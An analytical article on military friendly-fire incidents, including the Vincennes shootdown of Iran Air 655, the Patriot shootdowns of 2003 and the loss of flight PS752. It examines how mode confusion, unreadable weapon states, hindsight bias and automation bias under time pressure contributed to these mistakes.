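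The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025 and has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Engineers found that the IFF problem affected other kinds of ships besides cruisers, and in December 2025 officials told TWZ and other reporters that the software work was still under way. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives. A senior official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that might go wrong.

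### USS Vincennes, July 1988

Within weeks of the Gettysburg shootdown, American Homefront Project (2025) compared it with the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. The cruiser Vincennes shot down the Airbus over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and his superiors' comments on it. Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, so he could compare what the crew reported with what the computer recorded.

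The crew of the Vincennes had several reasons to expect an attack. They had been exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats since 6.43 am UTC. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and Iranian fighters had taken off from it during a battle in April.

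| Time (UTC) | What the ship's computer recorded | What the crew believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | The aircraft appears 47 nautical miles away, sending a code of the type that civilian aircraft use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6.50 | It climbs past 6,000 feet at 34 miles, still sending the same code | The identification supervisor sees a military code and announces a possible F-14 |
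| 6.51 | It climbs past 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells its commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles. An officer calls out that the aircraft may be an airliner |
| 6.52 | It comes within 20 miles at about 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 6.53 | It climbs past 11,000 feet at 16 miles | From about 15 miles, the crew reports that it is descending |
| 6.54 | It is at 12,950 feet and 10 miles away when the first missile leaves the ship | Rogers has given permission to fire |

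The ship's radar detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than one minute to decide, because the gunboats had taken up most of his attention until then. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed. To keep the other pointed at the boats, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

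The missiles hit when the airliner was 8 miles away. It had flown 2 miles since the launch, which took about 19 seconds at its recorded speed of 383 knots. To abort the missiles, someone would have had to realise the mistake and act within that time.

The F-14 report was probably based on a signal from an aircraft still on the ground. The identification supervisor read IFF codes with a separate device that received replies from one area at a time. The area did not move with the aircraft, so an operator had to adjust it by hand. The supervisor left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after selecting the airliner. Atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying radio signals unusually far, and a military aircraft at the airport could have supplied the code, which matched one that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

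The code appeared once, or possibly twice, but the crew went on treating the aircraft as an F-14, even after the officer suggested it might be an airliner and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark. At 6.52 one of the ship's warnings on the military distress frequency addressed an "Iranian F-14". The airline pilot would not have known that this meant him, even if he had been listening. The ship was also using the civilian distress frequency, but Fogarty thought that the pilot was probably too busy with take-off to monitor it.

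### Why did the crew report a climbing airliner as descending?

The false altitude reports came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who tracked aircraft, even though his own screen would have shown a steady climb. He repeated the reports at every opportunity so that the officers would not forget the aircraft while they fought the boats, and by the end he was reportedly shouting.

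Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for an explanation. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects a particular event unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. On this view, the coordinator had become convinced that an F-14 was attacking, so he perceived the aircraft doing what an attacking F-14 would do. Crist considered this the most reasonable explanation.

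Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, in which the coordinator confused altitude with range or read out only the range, which listeners took for altitude. The figures fit this well. When the airliner was 12 miles away, it was at about 12,000 feet. As it came closer, it climbed. Anyone who took miles for thousands of feet would have thought it was losing exactly 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate the coordinator reported. The match doesn't prove he mixed up the numbers. Three others on watch also believed the aircraft was descending, though perhaps only because they had heard him.

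Even if the error began as a slip, expectation helps explain why nobody caught it. Rogers's air warfare adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report without looking. He later told investigators that he "had no reason to doubt" the people who gave it to him.

Expectation also affected how officers read more ambiguous evidence. The airliner was well inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor, 3 to 4 miles from the centreline, but Rogers was used to airliners that kept to the centreline and found this one suspicious. The airliner sent out no radar signals that would identify it as a fighter, but the officers knew an F-14 could fly with its radar off.

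The crew's recent experience also suggested that the aircraft was military. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region had issued 150 challenges to aircraft and other contacts, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew could easily conclude that an aircraft it had to challenge was almost certainly military. But ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week, so the figures were a poor guide to whether an aircraft leaving a shared airport was military or civilian.

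The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the reports began only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision and a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. Fogarty believed Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. On the Gettysburg, by contrast, investigators partly blamed the crew's excessive trust in the ship's technology. A rule to trust the computer over the crew might have saved the airliner, but it would not have helped Hodges, whose screens showed friendly jets as unknown.

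Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider adding real-time altitude to the large Aegis screens that senior officers shared. He also wanted the IFF device to be able to follow a selected aircraft automatically. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. The Navy later developed stress training.

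### Recognition-primed decision making

The psychologist Gary Klein has an influential theory of how people make decisions this quickly, called recognition-primed decision making. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders, expecting to hear how they chose between options. The commanders said they seldom compared options. They recognised a fire as one of a familiar kind, and a workable response came to mind as they did.

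1. The commander matches the situation to a familiar pattern.
2. The pattern suggests which cues matter, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what action usually works.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the action, and changes or drops it if it seems likely to go wrong.
4. The commander acts and watches what happens. If events don't match expectations, the commander reconsiders what kind of situation this is.

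Choosing an action by matching the situation to a familiar pattern is fast because the commander considers only one action at a time. If the commander picks the wrong pattern, the action will probably be wrong too, unless they notice a mismatch.

The theory fits the Vincennes fairly well. The pattern was an Iranian fighter joining a sea battle, as in April. Rogers also noticed a mismatch, because the ship had picked up no radar signals from an F-14. He therefore refused when his air warfare adviser asked to fire at 20 miles. That gained him about a minute and a half, during which he received a false report that the aircraft was descending, which fitted the pattern.

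A fire commander can usually see the smoke, but Rogers relied mainly on what people told him about the aircraft nearby. He seldom checked aircraft on his own console because he thought his operators read theirs better. Klein's theory describes how one person recognises a pattern, but it doesn't explain how a false cue passes through a team to the person in charge. The Vincennes had also never been in combat before that day, so the crew knew about air attacks on their ship only from exercises and briefings.

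The crew of the Gettysburg probably matched the F/A-18 to the pattern of an incoming cruise missile. The strike group had shot down two such missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The investigators blamed the mistake partly on "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. A missile would not have replied to IFF either, so the missing reply gave the crew no reason to reconsider.

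The crew of the first jet also initially misread what they saw. When the Gettysburg launched its missile, they assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone. When the missile turned towards them, they realized they were wrong and ejected in time. The cruiser's crew had no comparably clear sign of their mistake before they fired.

It is hard to test the theory further on these cases. The public accounts of the Gettysburg investigation don't reveal how Hodges reasoned. It is also easy to make the theory fit any outcome by calling every correct shot a good match and every wrong one a bad match. Evidence that a commander had weighed several options side by side would count against the theory. Rogers gave investigators more than a dozen reasons for firing, but they don't show that he weighed options this way, because he listed them afterwards and they all concerned whether the aircraft was hostile.

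People also misidentify aircraft when no autonomous weapon is involved. In March 2026 a crewed Kuwaiti fighter reportedly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* leaves open whether a Patriot battery shot them down instead. It also leaves open whether the jets failed to send identification friend or foe (IFF) replies or the shooter failed to recognise those replies.

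### Hindsight in investigations

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who had learned the outcome of an obscure historical event rated that outcome as more likely than people who had not. They also believed they would have given much the same rating without being told.

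The same criticism applies to accident investigators. They know which track mattered and which report was false, and they can combine information that was scattered among many people at the time. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges against "the totality of information available" to him and called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The IFF faults stand out from the evening's other events to someone who knows the outcome, but the real missiles probably mattered more to the crew.

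Crowe judged Rogers in nearly the opposite way. "Given what was in his mind at the time," he wrote, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". This standard avoids hindsight but excuses almost any sincere mistake, because it accepts the commander's false picture of the situation. Crist had sent the air warfare adviser a private letter of censure for failing to check the altitude. Crowe advised against the letter, and Carlucci had it withdrawn.

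The two captains might have received opposite verdicts if their investigators had swapped standards. Hodges apparently believed that a missile was coming and that the friendly jets had landed, which would probably have satisfied Crowe. Rogers's ship had the correct altitude in its computer, and the totality of the information available on board counted against firing.

Some of the evidence is much less open to hindsight. The Gettysburg's crew logged the IFF faults before anyone knew what they would lead to. The tapes from the Vincennes corrected both early official statements and witnesses' memories. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Crowe had first announced that the airliner was diving and outside its corridor. Several of the ship's operators remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through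 that altitude only as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his senior advisers had selected on their own consoles.

Investigators also mostly study decisions that ended badly. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times, according to Marine Corps Times, so other captains may have fired on equally weak evidence and been right. If so, nobody would have examined their reasoning as closely. Waiting can end badly too. In 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an Iraqi aircraft, which hit the ship with missiles and killed 37 sailors. Fogarty listed that attack among the influences on Rogers's decision.

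The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner at the same time. Two of its sailors took the aircraft for a pilgrim flight, partly from its IFF code, and its captain judged that it was no threat to his ship. The published timeline includes no message from the Sides telling the Vincennes this. The crew's judgment shows that the evidence could be read correctly without hindsight, but their captain had an easier decision because the airliner was going to pass his ship rather than fly towards it, and he was not fighting gunboats.

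## What goes wrong when the weapon's state cannot be read?

An order that is safe when a weapon is in one state can fire it in another. In Iraq in April 2003, an American officer told Patriot crews to get their launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired at once and killed a US Navy pilot. Researchers call this kind of error "mode confusion", which means acting on a false belief about the machine's mode or state. Much of what they know about it comes from airline cockpits.

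### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, where the same key can do different things in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input. A later textbook chapter, *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, therefore treats it as a breakdown between person and machine, not as simple human error.

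An airliner's flight management system, a computer that can fly the aircraft from take-off to landing, can change mode without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or comes close to an unsafe condition. A pilot can therefore be wrong about the mode without having touched anything. The pilot may then fail to step in, an error that is harder to notice than pressing the wrong button.

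In 1990 an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people. Sarter and Woods write that the pilot had put the aircraft into "open descent" without realising it. In that mode the engines idle, the autopilot holds the chosen speed by lowering the nose, and any altitude limits the crew has programmed no longer apply. Pilots could select open descent by pulling the altitude knob. But the aircraft also entered it if the pilot dialled in a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous one and the autopilot was levelling off. The pilot apparently did this without knowing that the aircraft was so close. The crew discovered the mistake 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

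A mode can also change what a number means. In one airliner of the time, pilots used the same display to enter either a rate of descent or an angle of descent, and 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 150 knots, a 2.5-degree descent loses about 660 feet a minute, so a pilot who confused the two could descend nearly four times as fast as intended.

Sarter and Woods tested how well pilots keep track of automation modes by having 20 airline pilots fly a simulated trip with events chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge. When the pilots had to abort a take-off, 65% did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they left it on. Only four of the 20 managed the automation without error, and one was just following the standard procedure. Some of the others could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed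 it.

Later in the trip, air traffic control told the pilots to break off an automatic approach to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to do this, and 14 also believed that at least one wrong method would work, which could have delayed them. When the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed, about half the pilots did not know how the automation would respond.

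The pilots were professionals, so the findings probably apply to weapon crews better than findings from experiments with students do. But airline pilots have to track many more modes than a Patriot crew does, and the researchers designed the flight to catch them out.

Sarter and Woods blame both displays that make the automation's behaviour hard to interpret and users' faulty ideas of how it works. They quote the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, who said that pilots of highly automated aircraft most often ask what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods added the question of how the pilots ever got into that mode, which became the title of their best-known paper.

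Naval crews also have trouble reading the state of their systems. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. A sailor had accidentally transferred the steering to another console, so the helmsman thought it had failed. The crew took about three minutes to work out that the other console had control, and by then the ships were colliding. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, notes that the Navy initially blamed the crew, though later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software.

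### A test for ambiguous displays

In 2002 Asaf Degani, a NASA researcher, and Michael Heymann, an Israeli computer scientist, published a way to look for such problems before an accident. They describe the machine as a set of states and work out what each user action does in each one. The interface is inadequate if two states look alike to the user but the same action has different effects in each, and the difference matters for the user's task.

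The idea can be put in symbols. Let D(s) be what the user sees when the machine is in state s, and let R(s, a) be the result of taking action a in that state. For any two states s and t, and for every action a, an adequate interface satisfies this condition:

if D(s) = D(t), then R(s, a) = R(t, a)

Suppose a gun's console has one green light, which means that the power is on. The light looks the same whether the gun is loaded or empty, but pulling the trigger fires a shot only if the gun is loaded. The console therefore fails the test. It would pass if the user only ever switched the power off, because that works the same way in both states.

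Users can sometimes make up for a poor display by remembering what they have done. The only person who can load a gun may know whether it is loaded even without an indicator light. Degani and Heymann therefore examine the display together with what users have learned about the machine from training and manuals. Memory helps much less when a colleague, or the machine itself, can change the state without the user seeing it.

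The test shows whether the information is available, but not whether a busy person will take it in. The cockpit at Bangalore displayed the active mode, but the pilot may have missed the change because he didn't expect one. The test also covers only the states engineers have thought of.

### The Patriot shootdown of April 2003

Ten days before the Navy jet was lost, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado. The system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Patriot units then began keeping their launchers on standby as a safeguard, while staying in automatic mode.

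The radars had been showing nonexistent missiles since before the invasion. In *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) describes several weeks he spent with a Patriot battalion as a television reporter. Soldiers in Kuwait were once watching what looked like an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Riggs had left the unit by 2 April, so his account of that night relies on unnamed sources.

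Just after midnight, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission near Karbala. The sequence below combines the accounts of Riggs, the Army psychologist Hawley, and US Central Command, whose findings the Washington Post reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

1. A Patriot battery reports a ballistic missile to the battalion's command post, which also classifies the track as a missile.
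2. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detects a missile too. Its computer predicts that the missile will land on the battery itself.
3. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the command post, gives the order "Bring your launchers to ready".
4. The batteries are in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher is ready, the system fires two missiles.
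5. As a Patriot missile nears the target, it switches on its own seeker. There is no ballistic missile for it to find, but White's jet is nearby, and the seeker locks on to that.
6. The crews' screens show that they have destroyed the target, and they celebrate.

According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement, and either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would follow. The table shows how the system responds to a track it classifies as a hostile missile in each combination of mode and launcher status.

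| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Does not fire | Does not fire until an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | Does not fire | **Fires unless an operator stops it** |

The director's order moved the system from the left column to the right. In semi-automatic mode this would have saved time and left the decision to fire with a person, but in automatic mode it removed the only thing preventing a launch. The director could have made the order safe by first ordering the batteries to switch to semi-automatic mode, though they might then have been too slow to stop a real missile.

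Standby also made the mode harder to notice. While the launchers were on standby, the batteries behaved the same way in both modes (left column), so the director could not tell from their behavior which mode they were in. Without a hostile track, the order would have been harmless in both modes, so crews could have given it many times without learning that it could start an attack.

By Degani and Heymann's test, the director's display was inadequate if it looked the same in both modes. If it did show the mode, the director either didn't notice it or forgot it. Hawley's account is consistent with either explanation.

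Central Command found that matching reports also made the crews "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they were close together and following the same aircraft. Suppose that each radar shows a false missile on one night in 100. If the errors are independent, both radars will show one on only one night in 10,000. But if interference always affects both radars at once, both will show one on one night in 100, so the second radar adds no information.

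The accounts disagree about what the director ordered. Central Command says the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Riggs's sources and Hawley say the order was to bring the launchers up, and that the launch followed automatically. Central Command may have called it a launch order because a launch resulted. The exact sequence is hard to establish because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

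An Army board of inquiry recommended a general officer reprimand, a formal rebuke from a general, for the tactical director. The board believed the director had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley objected that this judgment was hindsight bias, and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and their commanders had encouraged.

The board's view has some merit. Operators could call up data on a track to see whether it was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. When a second F/A-18 appeared as a missile on the screen of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, that battery had orders to fire, but its officers checked the data and held fire. They had more time, though, and no missile seemed about to land on them. The battery that fired launched its missiles before anyone could check. The director would also have had to realise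 that the order had started an attack before thinking of aborting it.

Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Its investigation found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the public summary did not say which ones. Meanwhile, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission.

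The Army could have foreseen the false missile tracks, although *Machine Failing* concedes that, of the Patriot incidents in 2003, this one best fits the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that very complex, fast-moving systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody can predict. An internal Army report that Riggs quotes shows that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, and that nobody told the units in Kuwait. The danger of combining standby with automatic mode was perhaps easier to miss, because units had adopted the practice only days earlier.

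### An instrument that shows a wrong value

A crew that knows which mode its weapon is in can still make mistakes if an instrument is inaccurate. On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The crew operated a Tor, a Russian-made vehicle that carries a radar and short-range missiles. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting retaliation.

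Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a misaligned launcher. The crew had moved the vehicle and had not correctly realigned it to north, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees and an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be coming from another direction. The crew tried to report the target, got no answer and fired without permission.

A bearing error of 100 degrees makes an aircraft 10 kilometres away appear about 15 kilometres from its true position (2 × 10 × sin 50°). Its distance, height and speed still look right, so the track alone doesn't reveal the error. The crew could have found the mistake by comparing an aircraft's known position with its position on the screen, because the error affected every bearing equally.

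Iran was investigating its own forces, and Canada and Ukraine complained that its report left important questions unanswered. The misalignment might explain why the crew thought the airliner was a threat, but it doesn't explain why they fired without permission.

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) examine this shootdown alongside other air defence failures. They argue that operators can control such a weapon only if they understand how it selects targets, know enough about the situation and can question its decisions. A hidden alignment error especially harms operators' knowledge of the situation, because they may think they know it well when they don't.

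Patriot had a hidden error of its own in the Gulf War. In February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The battery's computer measured time in tenths of a second, but it stored a tenth as a binary number that was too small by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error came to

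100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travelling at about 1,700 metres a second covers nearly 600 metres in that time, so the radar searched for it in the wrong place. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error. *Machine Failing* reports that specialists already had a software fix but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. In their normal work, the crew would have seen no difference between a computer that had been on for 100 hours and one that had just started.

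A value can also be correct but belong to the wrong aircraft. This may have happened on the Vincennes, according to a reconstruction by a Navy captain, Kristen Ann Dotterway. The airliner first had the track number 4474. Aegis may then have automatically changed it to 4131, the number another ship was using for the airliner, and reassigned 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the correct altitude of the American aircraft, which was descending. This could explain why several people thought the airliner was descending, though it fits the coordinator's figures less well than a mix-up of range and altitude.

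### Training mode and combat mode

On 1 July 2016 a petty officer on a Taiwanese patrol ship launched a Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, while the ship was in harbour for a drill. Taiwan's navy said the console was in combat mode instead of training mode. The petty officer's supervisor had reportedly left the room. The missile flew about 75 kilometres and hit a Taiwanese fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three of the crew.

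This mistake is especially likely with training modes because designers make them resemble combat. Crews learn most from a drill if they see the same screens and press the same buttons as they would in battle. But they then repeatedly practise the actions that fire the weapon, with only the mode preventing a launch. A console that looked identical in training and combat modes would fail Degani and Heymann's test on the most dangerous action, firing the weapon.

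People can also make the opposite mistake and take a real attack for an exercise, or the confusion can start with the data a system receives. *Machine Failing* describes a false alarm in 1979, when data from a training tape got into American missile warning computers. The computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Operators who checked their console's mode would have found nothing wrong, because the simulated attack was in the incoming data.

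Some controls make it too easy to change a setting by accident. Hawley tested an early Patriot interface with users and later recalled, "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent so much money on it. *Machine Failing* blames the way the Pentagon buys software, in which contractors work from a fixed list of requirements and let operators try the system only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. This helps explain why poor interfaces survive testing, but it doesn't show how many accidents a better process would have prevented.

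### Software that loses contact with other software

An uncrewed vehicle and its autonomy software often come from different companies. An operator may then need to know the state of both and whether they are communicating properly.

On 23 June 2025 the US Navy was preparing to test a group of uncrewed boats in California. Support boats were towing the uncrewed boats, whose engines were in neutral, out of the harbour. One of the uncrewed boats suddenly accelerated, capsized the boat towing it and threw that boat's captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson put this down to an "inadvertent command" that had turned on the engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

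Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in the book *Project Maven*, which the blog Isegoria quotes in *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled a safety lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomous mode until it was far enough out to sea. Once in that mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres away from other objects, including the towboat it was tied to. It sped off, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, then turned towards the captain in the water. Another captain steered a boat between them, and a third boat pulled the captain out. The incident lasted three minutes, and the towboat's captain had no way to take control of the uncrewed boat.

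A rule to keep clear of other objects makes sense in open water, but a boat on a tow rope cannot follow it. The captain had no obvious way to tell that the lock was off, because a boat in neutral looks much the same whether the lock is on or off. As with Patriot's standby launchers, someone removed a safeguard that was keeping a dangerous mode from taking effect, without intending what followed. The Navy's team later added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

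In a second accident in July, one boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision, cites a person with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on human error and software failure. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software.

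Reuters and Manson emphasise different causes of the June accident, but both could be right. A slip on the dock could have unlocked the boat, and poor communication between programs could have made it harder to stop. The evidence for the communication failures is weaker because it comes from one anonymous source, and the Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment to Reuters. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the struck boat as motionless and the other as approaching at high speed. The moving boat might have lacked up-to-date information about the stalled one, or it might have had that information and failed to turn.

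No one was seriously hurt in either accident. Manson writes that the programme's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat.

### How often does an unreadable state do no harm?

Bode and Watts conclude from four air defence systems involved in shootdowns that operators are unintentionally "set up to fail", but four failures cannot show how often control breaks down. To judge how dangerous an ambiguous display is, investigators would also need to know how often crews face the same ambiguity and nothing happens.

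Patriot's rate of friendly fire in 2003 depends heavily on what one counts. Hawley counts 11 ballistic missile engagements, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. But Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 300, and one of them led to the F/A-18 shootdown, the rate per false track was about 0.3%.

To measure the risk of the director's order, investigators would have to count how often someone brought launchers to ready while the system was in automatic mode and had a false missile track. Neither figure gives that count, and the broken recorders could not supply it. The Army's published account of Patriot's performance did not mention the false tracks.

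A crew's own experience is also a poor guide. Suppose that one such order in 100 leads to an unintended launch. A crew that gives the order 30 times has a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of seeing no unintended launch, and if it sees none, it may reasonably conclude that the order is safe.

The risk can also change quickly once crews know about a problem. According to Riggs's sources, the day after White's death the battery had lost contact with the command post, and its screens showed 15 missiles at once. Its officers had authority to fire in that situation, but they no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

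Sarter and Woods could count the pilots who misunderstood the autothrottle because they watched all 20, including those who made no mistake. Tests of Patriot could provide similar figures for weapon crews. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script, but he did not say how many.

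## Does time pressure make people follow the machine?

People in a hurry catch fewer of a machine's mistakes, often because time pressure makes them worse at the task with or without the machine, rather than because they trust it more. In experiments, cadets and military personnel have deferred to AI less than many critics expected, though none of those experiments involved a weapon that fires unless someone stops it.

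At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI may pick targets faster than people can check them, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A person who can't keep up might approve whatever the computer recommends. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without testing it, that this happens. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, helped run one of the largest tests so far.

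### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong output because the machine produced it. A Patriot operator with this bias might authorise a shot at a friendly jet because the computer has classified it as a missile. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a correct output because it came from a machine, and might lead the operator to refuse to fire at a real missile.

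Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice from a machine, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no prompt. Participants in Bowden's air traffic experiment made errors of omission when they missed conflicts that the display had not highlighted.

Both biases are hard to prove because researchers have to show why a person made a decision. Someone who accepts a machine's wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake alone, or might have accepted the same advice from a colleague. To show automation bias, researchers need to compare decisions made with the machine's advice to decisions made with no advice or with a person's advice.

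An overall accuracy score can hide how often operators accept wrong recommendations. In an invented example, a computer recommends 100 shots, 10 of them wrong. Unhurried operators reject 7 of the 10, and rushed operators reject 5. If both groups accept all 90 correct recommendations, the unhurried group is 97% accurate and the rushed group 95%, but the rushed group takes 5 wrong shots instead of 3, an increase of two-thirds. Operators who accepted every recommendation would still score 90% while taking all 10 wrong shots.

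Real operators also reject some correct recommendations. The table adds this to the example and shows two ways that rushed operators might behave.

| | Unhurried | Rushed, group A | Rushed, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 10) | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations rejected (of 90) | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 91 | 89 | 93 |

Group B has the best score, although it allows more wrong shots than the unhurried operators do. Researchers can tell the two rushed groups apart by calculating sensitivity, which measures how well people distinguish wrong recommendations from correct ones:

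d′ = z(share of wrong ones rejected) − z(share of correct ones rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, the reverse of the Φ used earlier for response times. The unhurried operators have a sensitivity of 0.52 + 1.50 = 2.02. Group A's sensitivity falls to 0 + 1.50 = 1.50, because these operators have become worse at spotting errors. Group B's is 0 + 2.01 = 2.01, almost the same as without the rush. Only group B is following the machine more, because its operators can still judge the advice but have become more willing to accept it.

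### Less time, more missed errors

In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a computer's advice. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. They also detected fewer of the computer's errors, according to a summary of the experiment by Salatino, Prével and colleagues in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025).

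Tatasciore and Loft also varied transparency, the degree to which a display shows what the automation is doing, why, and what is predicted to happen next. Greater transparency made participants more accurate, but it didn't offset the effect of time pressure. This may be because people need time to read and use an explanation, and participants under time pressure had only half as long.

Rieger and Manzey got different results from two studies. In one, which Salatino and colleagues also describe, participants screened X-ray images of luggage, either alone or with a computer's help. Those with help agreed with many of the computer's incorrect recommendations. But participants did worse with 4.5 seconds per image than with 9 whether or not they had help, so part of the problem was too little time to look at the luggage, which more scepticism about the computer would not have fixed.

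Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had participants look for target letters in a simulated medical image. Time pressure lowered the sensitivity of people who searched alone, but it did not measurably harm the performance of people with a highly reliable aid. The researchers found the same pattern whether they changed the time limit from trial to trial or, in a second version of the test, from block to block.

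They also tracked how much of the image participants searched. Participants searched less when they were rushed and when they had the aid, so they seem to have followed its advice without checking thoroughly. Yet participants with the aid always did worse than the aid alone. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have matched the aid, so participants must have overruled correct recommendations often enough to outweigh any errors they caught.

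A finding of no harm from time pressure is only partly reassuring for a weapon crew. Suppose an aid is right 98 times out of 100. An operator who accepts everything is right 98 times, and one who catches half the errors is right 99 times. That difference hardly shows in average accuracy, but catching those errors is the main reason to have an operator.

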